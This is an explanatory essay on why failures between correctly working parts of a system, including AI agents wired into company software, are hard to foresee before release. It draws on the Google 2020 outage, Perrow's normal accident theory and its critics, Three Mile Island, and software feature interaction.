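# Why unexpected interactions in deployed AI systems are hard to foresee before release

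## What an interaction failure is

An interaction failure is a failure caused by a mismatch between parts of a system that each meet their own specification. Engineers know such failures from spacecraft and cloud computing, and companies now meet them when they connect an AI model to their databases, ticket queues, code and staff. The model's developer can test the model and the company can test its database without anyone testing what passes between the two. It is often hard to settle whether anyone could have predicted such a failure before release, partly because people mean different things by "predicted". An outage at Google in December 2020 is a useful first case because the company published the sequence of events in some detail.

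### The Google outage of December 2020

On 14 December 2020, from 03:46 to 04:33 US Pacific time, Google could not confirm who its users were. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (The Interface, 2020), lookups failed for all Google user accounts, and servers returned errors on virtually all traffic that required a login. Gmail, YouTube and Google's office applications went down together. The outage also affected business customers, disrupting about 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage service, according to *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (Bergen and Grant, 2020).

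The trouble lay in the User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for every account and handles the credentials that log people in. It stores its data in a database spread over many machines, one of which, the leader, coordinates updates so that the copies agree. A separate automated system sets the service's quota, the amount of storage it may use. Google's incident report, which SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes at length, gives this sequence:

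1. In October, during a migration, engineers registered the User ID Service with a new quota system. They left parts of the old quota system in place.
2. Those leftover parts reported the service's usage as 0.
3. A grace period on enforcing quota limits delayed any effect, so for weeks nothing happened.
4. The grace period ran out, and the automation cut the quota. Google had safety checks against many unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a reported load of zero for a single service.
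5. With its quota cut, the database leader could no longer write updates.
6. Most of the data that the service read soon became outdated. For security reasons the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, and so the lookups behind every login failed.

Each of these parts is hard to fault on its own. A quota system should reclaim storage from a service that uses none, and a login service should refuse stale data, which might let in someone whose access has ended. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), a study of failures between cloud systems, attributes the failure to a reading of 0 from a monitor that engineers had deregistered. The quota system used that reading as the expected load for the User ID Service. According to the paper, the link between the two systems could not distinguish a monitor with nothing left to measure from a service that nobody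 uses, because both produce a 0.

Others describe the same events differently. Google's report states that the old system "incorrectly reported" the usage, and SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* attributes the outage to a bug in the quota management system. Whether the outage began with a faulty part depends on the monitor's specification. The monitor violated it if it required a true usage figure at all times, but not if it covered only registered services. Perhaps nobody ever wrote a rule for a monitor in that position. Tang and colleagues' reading seems more useful in practice, because repairing the monitor alone would have left the quota system ready to act on a false zero from another source.

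### Interaction, component and dependency failures

A component failure starts when one part breaks or violates its own specification. Google reported an example in January 2026. Engineers deployed a faulty code change to a synchronization job, a program that copies account data from a primary store to a secondary one. The job then wrote invalid or empty information into the secondary store for some accounts, and other services displayed it. The primary store still held the correct data. An engineer who knew nothing about the downstream services could have seen that the job was doing the wrong thing by examining it alone.

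In a dependency failure, a component becomes unavailable and the components that rely on it cannot handle its absence. Google Cloud (2026) described one that occurred in its London region in October 2026, when a zone there went offline. Services elsewhere in the region kept calling components in that zone and waiting for replies until the calls timed out, and customers' jobs stalled. The fix is to give the callers a way to continue, or to stop cleanly, when they get no reply.

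An interaction failure can happen when every part is available and correct. Tang and colleagues treat this as the defining feature. Neither system is buggy by its own specification, so nobody can find the cause by examining either one alone. They also note that testing for these failures differs from testing for dependency failures, which a team can expose by deliberately switching services off and watching what the rest of the system does. Engineers call this established practice fault injection or chaos engineering. Switching off the quota system at Google would have revealed nothing about the zero. To find an interaction failure, a tester has to produce the faulty exchange itself, and so must either think of it first or have a method that generates it.

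### The parts of an AI deployment

An AI model that a company deploys is one part of a larger system. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The company or its supplier writes instructions that tell the model what its job is and what to avoid. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and limits. Tools are other programs that the model can use, for instance to query a database, send an email or delete a file. A tool call is a request from the model to one of these programs. Stored memory is the notes and records that the harness keeps from one session and gives to the model in a later one. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

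Besides its tools, the agent interacts with the company's own systems, such as accounts, customer records, ticket queues and code. Most of these follow conventions that their makers set long before anyone planned to connect a model. The agent also interacts with the people who approve what it proposes or act on what it produces. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count review and approval processes as part of the "AI system", along with data pipelines, user interfaces and staff incentives. They argue that benchmark scores describe the model, which is only one component of that system. Good scores are necessary, in their view, but don't establish that the deployed system is safe, because accidents can occur even when no component has failed.

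Different organisations usually make these parts. One firm trains the model, another may write the harness, a third sells the accounting software, and the company that uses them all writes the instructions. Each has a specification, or at least an idea, of what its own part should do, but often nobody has one for the whole system. *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes the same trend in cloud computing, where engineers have split large programs into small services. Each service has become simpler, while the interactions between services have become more complex and varied.

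Suppose a company instructs an agent to pay every supplier invoice that a manager has approved, that is due and that the company has not yet paid. The accounting system keeps a record for each invoice, with a "payment date" field. When the company pays an invoice individually, the system fills in that field. When the company settles forty invoices from one supplier in a single transfer, the system enters the date only on the transfer's record and leaves the field empty on all forty invoices. The system's own reports allow for this by looking up the transfer before listing any invoice as unpaid.

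The agent queries the database and gets back an approved invoice for €4,200 that was due last week and has no payment date. It concludes that the company still owes the money and prepares a payment. A manager sees a real supplier, the right amount and a valid approval, and confirms the payment. The payment tool sends the money, and the supplier has now been paid twice.

The database returned what it held, the tool paid what the agent requested, and the manager checked what was on the screen. In the accounting system an empty field meant "see the transfer", but the agent took it to mean "unpaid". Tang and colleagues list undefined values that two systems interpret differently among the recurring patterns in ordinary software, so AI did not introduce the problem. With small changes, the double payment would be a different kind of failure. If a bug had wiped the payment dates from the database,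 it would be a component failure. If the database had gone offline and the agent had paid everything on an old list because it could not check, it would be a dependency failure.

This failure could also be seen as the model's own mistake, since a careful clerk would have asked what the empty field meant. That view has some merit, and it is harder to settle for a model than for a quota system. A conventional program usually has a written specification, or at least code that an engineer can read line by line. The nearest equivalent for a model in a business is its instructions, which are in ordinary language and seldom mention empty fields. The agent in the example did not violate its instructions. When instructions don't cover a case, distinguishing a component failure from an interaction failure requires judgement, and two competent investigators may classify the same incident differently.

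### Three grades of foresight

After an incident like this, somebody is likely to say that nobody foresaw it. They may mean that nobody knew this type of failure could occur (a lack of foresight about the kind), that people knew of the type but not how often to expect it (the rate), or only that nobody knew when or where a particular failure would happen (the case).

For the paying agent, knowing the kind of failure means knowing that it can mistake an empty payment date for an unpaid invoice. Knowing the rate means knowing that it does so on, say, one invoice in 3,000. Knowing the case means knowing that it will pay this supplier's €4,200 a second time on Thursday. A company can know some of this without the rest, much as a card issuer can estimate its yearly fraud losses without knowing which card a thief will use next. What the company should do depends on what it didn't know. If it didn't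 know that the agent could misread the field, it needs a better search for hazards before release. If it knew but badly underestimated how often this happens, it needs to measure the rate, perhaps by counting how many past invoices it settled by combined transfer. If it knew the rate and accepted it, it still needs to catch individual double payments before the money leaves.

Whether a kind of failure was foreseen also depends on how narrowly it is described. Google's engineers had a grace period and a set of safety checks on quota changes, so they presumably expected that some automated changes would be wrong. In that broad sense they had foreseen this kind of failure, but they had not provided for a cut that followed a zero reading for a single service. Kroll and colleagues recount a similar gap in a model that US healthcare providers used to pick out patients in need of extra care. Its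 developers worried explicitly about bias but used each patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. Every failure counts as foreseen if the description is as loose as "something will go wrong between these two systems", and none does if it is detailed enough, so a reasonable standard is that the description should be specific enough for an engineer to know what to check or change.

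### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Calling a failure unforeseeable is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody foresaw it. It means that people could not have foreseen the failure with the information, methods and resources they had at the time. Incident reports rarely contain enough evidence to support this claim.

Some of the best evidence on the difference comes from an article for USENIX, the computing association, in which Google engineers describe an incident they date to 2021. It closely resembles the December 2020 outage, though they do not connect the two. An automated tool, the "rightsizer", lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The engineers examined the tool with a form of hazard analysis, a structured search, done before operation, for the conditions under which a system could cause harm. They asked whether the tool itself could misbehave,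 whether it could receive wrong information or none, whether its commands could fail to arrive, and whether the quota system could mishandle them. Asking about wrong information quickly led them to a worrying scenario. The usage figure came from a complicated calculation using several data collectors, and if it were too low, the tool would react "exactly as designed" and leave the service with too little quota. Until then, staff had put much effort into the formula for adjusting quotas but had understood its inputs less well.

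That suggests this kind of failure was foreseeable with modest effort, since the engineers estimate that each analysis takes weeks of work. Their account calls for some caution because they advocate the method and were writing after the incident, when it is easier to know where to look. They also report finding hundreds of scenarios in other Google systems before any outage occurred, but they don't report how many would ever have led to one, so their work gives little help in estimating how often such failures occur.

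Somebody could have foreseen the 2021 case too. The rightsizer calculated the lower quota, then waited several weeks before applying it so that a person could step in if the figure was wrong. During those weeks, Google's own systems contained the name of the affected service and the size of the cut, but nobody received a message about it.

Kroll and colleagues claim more broadly that this is typical. They argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that such disasters arose from inherently unforeseeable interactions. Before the Challenger launch, some people among NASA's scattered teams and contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail. The argument is a useful corrective, but its evidence comes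 from famous disasters that investigators studied in detail afterwards. Investigators who search for early warnings will usually find some, and nobody keeps a comparable record of warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

Some failures are ones no one has thought of at all. In *STPA for Software Systems*, a workshop by three Google staff, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) call these "unknown unknowns". In their judgement as practitioners, which is not based on a count, most of them come from complex interactions, even where everything works to specification. They are optimistic that a methodical search can find many of these failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow, by contrast, thought some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways and in which changes spread too fast for anyone to step in.

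## Accident theory and the dispute over inevitable failure

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems. The book grew out of the near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If he was right, and if companies are now building the kind of system he described around AI models, then testing before release can make interaction failures rarer but cannot rule them out. Critics have attacked nearly every step of his argument.

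### Perrow's argument

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article restating the theory, begins with the claim that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all go wrong in small ways. Engineers expect these failures and add backups, buffers and alarms, which handle almost all of them.

Perrow uses "interactive complexity" for the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible sequences. It is high where one component serves several others, where controls affect each other, and where operators must infer the system's state from indirect readings. A chemical plant that heats one stage of a process with waste heat from another is complex in this sense, but an assembly line is not, because a stoppage in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. When two or three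 small failures interact in a complex system, they may create a situation that designers did not foresee and that manuals and training do not cover, and the safeguards may not stop it.

The operators then have to respond to something they do not recognise. Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that people in this position usually assume something familiar is happening and act accordingly. They might still recover if they had time, but in a tightly coupled system the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. A change in one part quickly forces changes in others, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack and few substitutes.

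Perrow concludes that the possibility of such an accident is part of the design. He calls it a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means inherent, though these accidents may be very rare. He thinks that accidents caused by a single component failure are far more common, and that people could prevent them. He does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of Challenger as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

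### Three Mile Island

A reactor's core must stay covered with cooling water. At Three Mile Island, a tank called the pressurizer kept that water under pressure, and a relief valve on the tank could open to release excess pressure. In Perrow's account, the accident of March 1979 probably began when a faulty valve elsewhere let water into the plant's water-purification equipment. The relief valve then opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape.

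An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed when it was open. The indicator was working as designed, but it showed only the signal that the control system had sent to the valve. Readings from the drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but staff could not rely on them because the valve had already been leaking for weeks. Somebody had also left two other valves closed after a routine test.

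Emergency pumps began forcing water in at high pressure. The operators saw pressure rising in the pressurizer but falling in the core, which made no sense to them, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut back the pumps. With too little water, more than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

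Evidence of the true situation was available throughout. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, temperature readings at the core's outlet exceeded the instruments' 700°F limit about 32 minutes into the accident, and the operators assumed the instruments had failed. That was reasonable, since other instruments were malfunctioning. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printed log fell as much as an hour and a half behind. Perrow counts four failures and thinks the operators would have easily handled any one of them alone.

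### Whether anyone had warned of it

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that Three Mile Island, the theory's best example, was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He argues that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident.

Perrow's 1981 article contains much of the material for this objection. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo passed slowly between departments.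 When a colleague finally asked about it, the manager responsible replied with something like "it's okay, no problem." An engineer at another utility had also described how such an accident would unfold, in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Two months before the accident, the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

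Perrow answers that warnings stand out only after an accident. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody had a workable way of analysing them. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox insisted that communication had not failed and that the memo simply had a low priority. Some of the company's experts also feared the opposite danger, that operators who kept the pumps running would fill the pressurizer. After the accident the company sent out the new instruction, but it proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the company moved back towards the old one.

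Both writers seem to be partly right, but about different degrees of foresight. Engineers in two organisations had foreseen this kind of failure closely enough to propose a specific change to an operating instruction, so "unforeseeable" is too strong. Recognising the failure as it happened was much harder, because the operators had to decide about the pumps before they could tell which type of accident they were in. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who testified agreed with this. Hopkins's explanation mainly concerns what the industry should have done in the preceding eighteen months, and it does little to show that the operators could have worked out what to do that morning.

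### The grid

Perrow sorts systems by type of interaction and degree of coupling, and expects system accidents mainly where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. Some of his placements follow.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

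Engineers can usually say how a dam could fail, even though the failure can be disastrous. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) objects that the theory's concepts are too ill-defined to settle what it covers. For example, Perrow's chart puts the assembly line among the loosely coupled systems, but the sociologist John Downer, who largely accepts the theory, uses it as an example of tight coupling because one stoppage halts the whole line. The chart is hard to use for prediction if people sympathetic to the theory can place the same system in opposite halves of it.

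Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compare the grid with accident records and find a poor match. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are both in the dangerous corner, yet aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They also cite the many accidents at oil refineries and chemical plants as evidence against Perrow's favourable rating of manufacturing. That example seems mistaken, since Perrow lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing, in the dangerous corner.

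Perrow could reply that his claim is about what can happen in a system, not how often it happens. That would protect the theory, but the grid would then give a company no reason to expect more trouble from one design than from another. He also conceded, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have placed some systems on the grid using a rough idea of how often each type had accidents. If he did, those placements cannot be used to explain the accidents.

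Leveson and colleagues think the deeper mistake was to classify whole industries, because engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, and their choices differ within one industry. Perrow's article on Three Mile Island supports them. In the Babcock & Wilcox design, the steam generators that carried heat away from the reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes. In two designs by other firms, this took 15 and 30 minutes. The Babcock & Wilcox design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, the company gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

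### Organisations with few accidents

Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, while complexity calls for local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of odd combinations of small failures. He doubted that any organisation could provide both for a system that was complex and tightly coupled, and saw no clear solution short of massive redesign and a loss of efficiency.

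Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, the organisational theorist Karl Weick and others answered by studying organisations that appeared to avoid such failures, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. The two sides initially agreed more than the later dispute suggests. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) open *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* with the expectation that most organisations doing such work will at some point fail spectacularly, an idea they grant "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory". On the carriers, they found a steep formal hierarchy and, to their surprise, a crew that worked flexibly from day to day. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the proposed solution as leaving many decisions to people on the spot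 while keeping goals and safety culture uniform from the top.

Leveson and colleagues examine a standard example, the aircraft carrier on which even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. They argue that this works because the sailor can only abort, which is nearly always safe with little other traffic nearby. Aborting a landing at a busy airport is less safe, and some pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The sailor's discretion is safe because the designers had already separated the carrier from other traffic. The same reasoning would support letting any clerk hold a payment that an AI agent has prepared, provided that a late payment does no serious harm, but it gives much less support to letting the clerk improvise a different payment.

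They also object to how the researchers chose their cases. Someone who studies only organisations with good records cannot tell whether their practices produced those records. These organisations also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, technology that changed slowly, and a mission in which safety was the purpose or close to it. A company that connects a new AI model to its accounts has none of these advantages.

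The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to compare the two schools on the same evidence, accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate, because group interests had made training ineffective and the organisations often failed to learn from their accidents. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good. Perrow is not a neutral source on this result, and the outcomes alone cannot settle the dispute. Leveson and colleagues point out that one reader may credit luck for keeping Sagan's near misses from becoming accidents, while another may credit the system's defences. Sagan's findings about learning are stronger evidence, because they describe what the organisations did. But those findings concern interests and power, and Hopkins argues that adding such factors to Perrow's theory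 replaces it rather than extending it.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the schools by considering time. A disciplined organisation has few accidents for years, but meanwhile its staff find quicker ways of working and move away from the written procedure. Scott Snook, who studied a friendly-fire shooting of two US helicopters, called this process practical drift. When an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they no longer can. On this view, high-reliability theory describes the years with few accidents, and Perrow's theory describes the failure that ends them. Shrivastava and colleagues add that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the life of the system. That seems the right way to treat the word "inevitable", which is of little use to a company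 without a time period.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's main complaint about both schools is that they assume accidents start with something failing, and so confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other.

Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Extending the lander's legs during the descent produced spurious sensor signals, as engineers knew it normally would. The software treated these signals as evidence of landing, because its programmers had been told that was what they meant, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

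This is an interaction failure, and Perrow's theory does not strictly cover it, because he defines even a minor incident as a failure of some part. The gap affects the choice of remedy. Perrow argued that efforts to make complex systems safer tend to add complexity and so create new ways to fail. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about redundancy, the use of duplicate parts. Managers approved Challenger's last launch partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues reply that designers can also eliminate a hazard or separate parts that need not be connected, which can make a system simpler.

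In their alternative account, an accident is a loss of control over the system's behaviour. Designers identify safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for the system to stay safe, and controllers, which may be people or software, enforce them. Every controller relies on a process model, its representation of the current state of what it controls, and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong. The lander's software registered a touchdown while the craft was still in the air, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed that an open valve was closed.

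The double payment described earlier fits this account well. The constraint is that the company pays each invoice once, and neither the agent nor the manager had the information to enforce it. A second manager looking at the same screen would have approved the payment too, but a query to the record of combined transfers would have stopped it.

Like "complexity", "inadequate control" can describe every accident after the event, because any accident violates some constraint that somebody could have written down. The account's value depends on whether people can find the missing constraints beforehand, which is the aim of the hazard analysis that Google's engineers applied to their quota tool.

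### Failures that no test would have caught

Perrow and most of his critics assume that accidents outside his special category are foreseeable in principle, given enough care. Downer (2010) disputes this in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. He argues that some accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents, happen because engineers held a belief that was reasonable and well supported but false.

His case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. One flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels bounded by straps, so that a tear would open a single flap and let the pressure out harmlessly. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed that tiny cracks around rivets could not grow that long between inspections.

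Boeing had tested these beliefs. It pressurised and depressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. It also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section to imitate a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as intended. But the test section was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, flew in warm salt air and had bonding flaws that let in salt water. Small cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

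Downer argues that no test reproduces the world completely. Engineers must decide which conditions matter, and they base that decision on the same theory that the test is supposed to check. He expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative systems and to recur until someone works out the cause, so engineers can learn a great deal from the first one. The exact coincidence behind a normal accident, by contrast, may never happen again.

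Aloha may have been more foreseeable than Downer suggests. The industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that led to cracking, and US investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. Testing old, salt-damaged fuselages would have been possible, if slow and expensive. Downer's argument establishes that passing a test never proves the assumptions behind it, but he doesn't estimate how often a false assumption goes undetected. The argument still applies readily to AI agents. A tester who builds trial invoices has to decide what a normal invoice looks like. If none of the trial invoices was settled by a combined transfer, the agent can pass every trial and still pay twice in service. Where many companies use the same agent with the same accounting software, the first double payment shows that the others could have the same problem.

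### Where AI belongs on the grid

Several writers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, built on earlier papers by Maas (2018) and Chan (2021). They rated the AI models of the time as highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change as developers connected models to cars, credit cards and other services, and they concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time. They also added two properties to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling: availability, since almost anyone can obtain a model, and incompleteness, since models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do badly on unfamiliar data.

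Bianchi and colleagues base their case for complexity partly on size. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they cite, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. But Perrow's complexity concerns how parts interact, not size. As Downer notes, a sheet of advanced composite material can be very sophisticated and still count as simple. Bianchi and colleagues have a stronger argument from the history of machine translation. Older systems worked in separate stages, and checks between the stages could catch an error. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. This fits Perrow's description of complex systems, whose marks include indirect information and limited understanding.

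They also write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not count it as a system accident. The slip suggests that people can easily apply "normal accident" to any disaster in a complicated system, which is why the claim that AI will have one needs to be stated more precisely.

Williams and Yampolskiy pay more attention to the system in which a model operates. They argue that giving AI components a broader role makes that system harder for its operators to understand, and they warn that attempts to help the operators can backfire. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion, and software that explains an AI system's faults could do the same when its explanations are wrong. In that case, an alert that only indicates a malfunction may be easier to work with.

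Leveson's objection to placing whole industries on the grid also applies to AI. The same model can draft letters that an employee reads and edits, which leaves plenty of slack, or send payments that nobody sees until the bank statement arrives, which leaves almost none. Coupling therefore depends mostly on how the model is deployed. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' examples, children were able to order toys through Amazon's voice assistant only because it had access to a credit card. Some of the complexity comes from the model itself, which is opaque in any deployment, and the rest depends on what the company connects to it.

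Separate deployments can also be coupled through a shared model. Perrow's list of the traits of complex systems includes common-mode connections, in which one part serves many others. A model that thousands of companies use is such a part, and a change to it can alter all their systems on the same day, even if each company has carefully built delays into its own.

Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen as a way to loosen coupling, but it works only if the pause gives someone a real chance to notice the problem. The manager's approval step in the invoice example and the waiting period in Google's quota tool loosened coupling only in the sense that they added time. Neither delay brought the right information to a person who could act on it.

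### What would count against the theory

No observation could refute the claim that a system will eventually have an accident, since a long period without one shows only that it hasn't happened yet. A comparative claim is more useful because evidence could refute it. Among systems with similar hazards and amounts of use, the complex and tightly coupled ones should suffer more harm from interactions nobody planned for.

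To test Perrow's theory fairly, researchers would have to score each system's design before looking at its accidents, which would avoid the circularity he admitted. According to Perrow, Wolf and Berniker (1999) found ways to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and their results supported the theory. For AI, researchers could compare deployments that use the same model for similar work but differ in how long an action waits before taking effect, whether anyone can reverse it and how many other systems it affects. If damage from unplanned interactions were just as common in the loosely coupled deployments as in the tightly coupled ones, that would count against the theory.

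Perrow accepted the outcome of the year 2000 computer problem as evidence against his expectations. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the date would set off a chain of failures around the world. Programmers repaired many systems in advance, so it was not a clean test. But numerous failures still occurred, including in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, and they stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory suited single systems better than the looser connections between them.

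The records needed for a fair comparison are mostly missing for AI. Perrow complained that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident never visit the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Collections of AI incidents have the same gap. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in one public database. But a database of failures doesn't count the similar deployments that ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

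## Software theory: why correct parts combine badly

After a physical accident, investigators can often find a part that is worn, stuck or corroded. Software doesn't wear out, but telephone engineers learned decades ago that programs that each worked properly could still go wrong when they ran together.

### Feature interaction in telephony

Since the 1960s, when computers began to control their switches, telephone companies have offered features that customers can add to the basic service. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A feature interaction is behaviour that appears only when two features, each correct on its own, operate together.

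Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, give the usual example, which involves two telephone features. Call waiting lets someone who is already on the phone accept a second call. Call forwarding on busy sends a call to another number when the line is engaged. If a customer with both features is on the phone when a new call arrives, call waiting should offer the call to the customer and call forwarding should send it to the other number. The exchange can't do both, even though each feature would pass any test an engineer ran on it alone.

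When two telephone features both respond to a busy line, the result depends on a detail that neither feature's description covers. *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) models features as layers above the basic call software. When that software finds the line busy, the top layer gets the message first and may consume it, so a lower feature never receives it. The order of the layers therefore decides who answers the call. Setting priorities makes the result predictable, but as Zave points out, the losing feature then fails to act when its own description says it must. Manufacturers have to choose which feature gets priority, and one office system chose differently for two kinds of telephone, according to ManualsLib's *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*. If a telephone is busy and already has another call waiting, further calls go to the attendant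 on analogue telephones, but not on the maker's own models with a call-waiting key.

Some interactions are useful, and Zave argues that whether an interaction is good or bad is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, a call to Alice should go on to Carol. If Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice has borrowed his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, so an engineer who examined only the software could not tell which behaviour was correct.

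### Architectural mismatch

Parts can also clash because their makers made different assumptions about the system around them. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, describe how this happened to them at Carnegie Mellon University when they built Aesop, a program that generates design tools for software engineers. They planned to assemble most of its foundations from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools, and a mechanism for calling procedures in other programs. They chose parts that were all written in C or C++, had been used successfully in other projects, and had source code available. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was huge and slow.

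One of the worst problems was that three of the four parts had their own event loops, and the loops were incompatible. An event loop is the code that waits for messages and determines what runs next. The team had to work out how one loop functioned and rewrite it to check for another's events, and ran out of time to adapt the third. The database was designed for tools that work independently, so it treated simultaneous access as a conflict and locked the data. But Aesop's tools handed work to one another, and with those locks they would have either blocked each other permanently or left the data inconsistent. The team had to build its own transaction manager on top of the database.

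Garlan and colleagues sort the conflicting assumptions into four groups: assumptions about the components, the connections between them, the overall structure, and the order in which engineers build the pieces. Almost no one writes these assumptions down, and the team thought engineers lacked the vocabulary to do so. Their account covers a single project that they ran themselves, so it explains how mismatch arises but not how common it is.

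Most of Aesop's mismatches were also easy to notice, because they made the software slow, bulky or unable to run. The double payment described earlier, however, comes from a mismatch over what an empty date field means, and the software runs smoothly while the money goes out. In a follow-up, also called *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) reported that the problem had persisted despite better standards and tools. They thought developers could observe mismatch fairly easily in a working prototype, but would find it substantially harder to deal with in a system that changes its own configuration while running. An agent that selects its tools during a task resembles that harder case, because the combination of parts may not exist until the task has started.

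### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers normally limit the effects of a change by hiding a part's inner workings behind an interface. If the interface stays the same, changes behind it shouldn't affect other parts. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning weakens this protection. Developers use machine learning precisely where they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic, so they can specify little of it in an interface.

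"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that makes predictions from inputs x₁ to xₙ learns during training how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others. If the typical values of x₁ change and the developers retrain the model, the weights on the other n − 1 inputs may all change too. The same can happen when they add or remove an input or adjust a training setting.

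Correcting an error in one part of a system can make the whole system perform worse. Suppose one input has always been slightly wrong, and the model has learned to compensate. When the team that supplies the input corrects it, the model still adjusts for an error that no longer exists. Sculley and colleagues add that the suppliers may not know who uses their data. If the data are another model's predictions, for example, other teams can read them from a log file without telling anyone.

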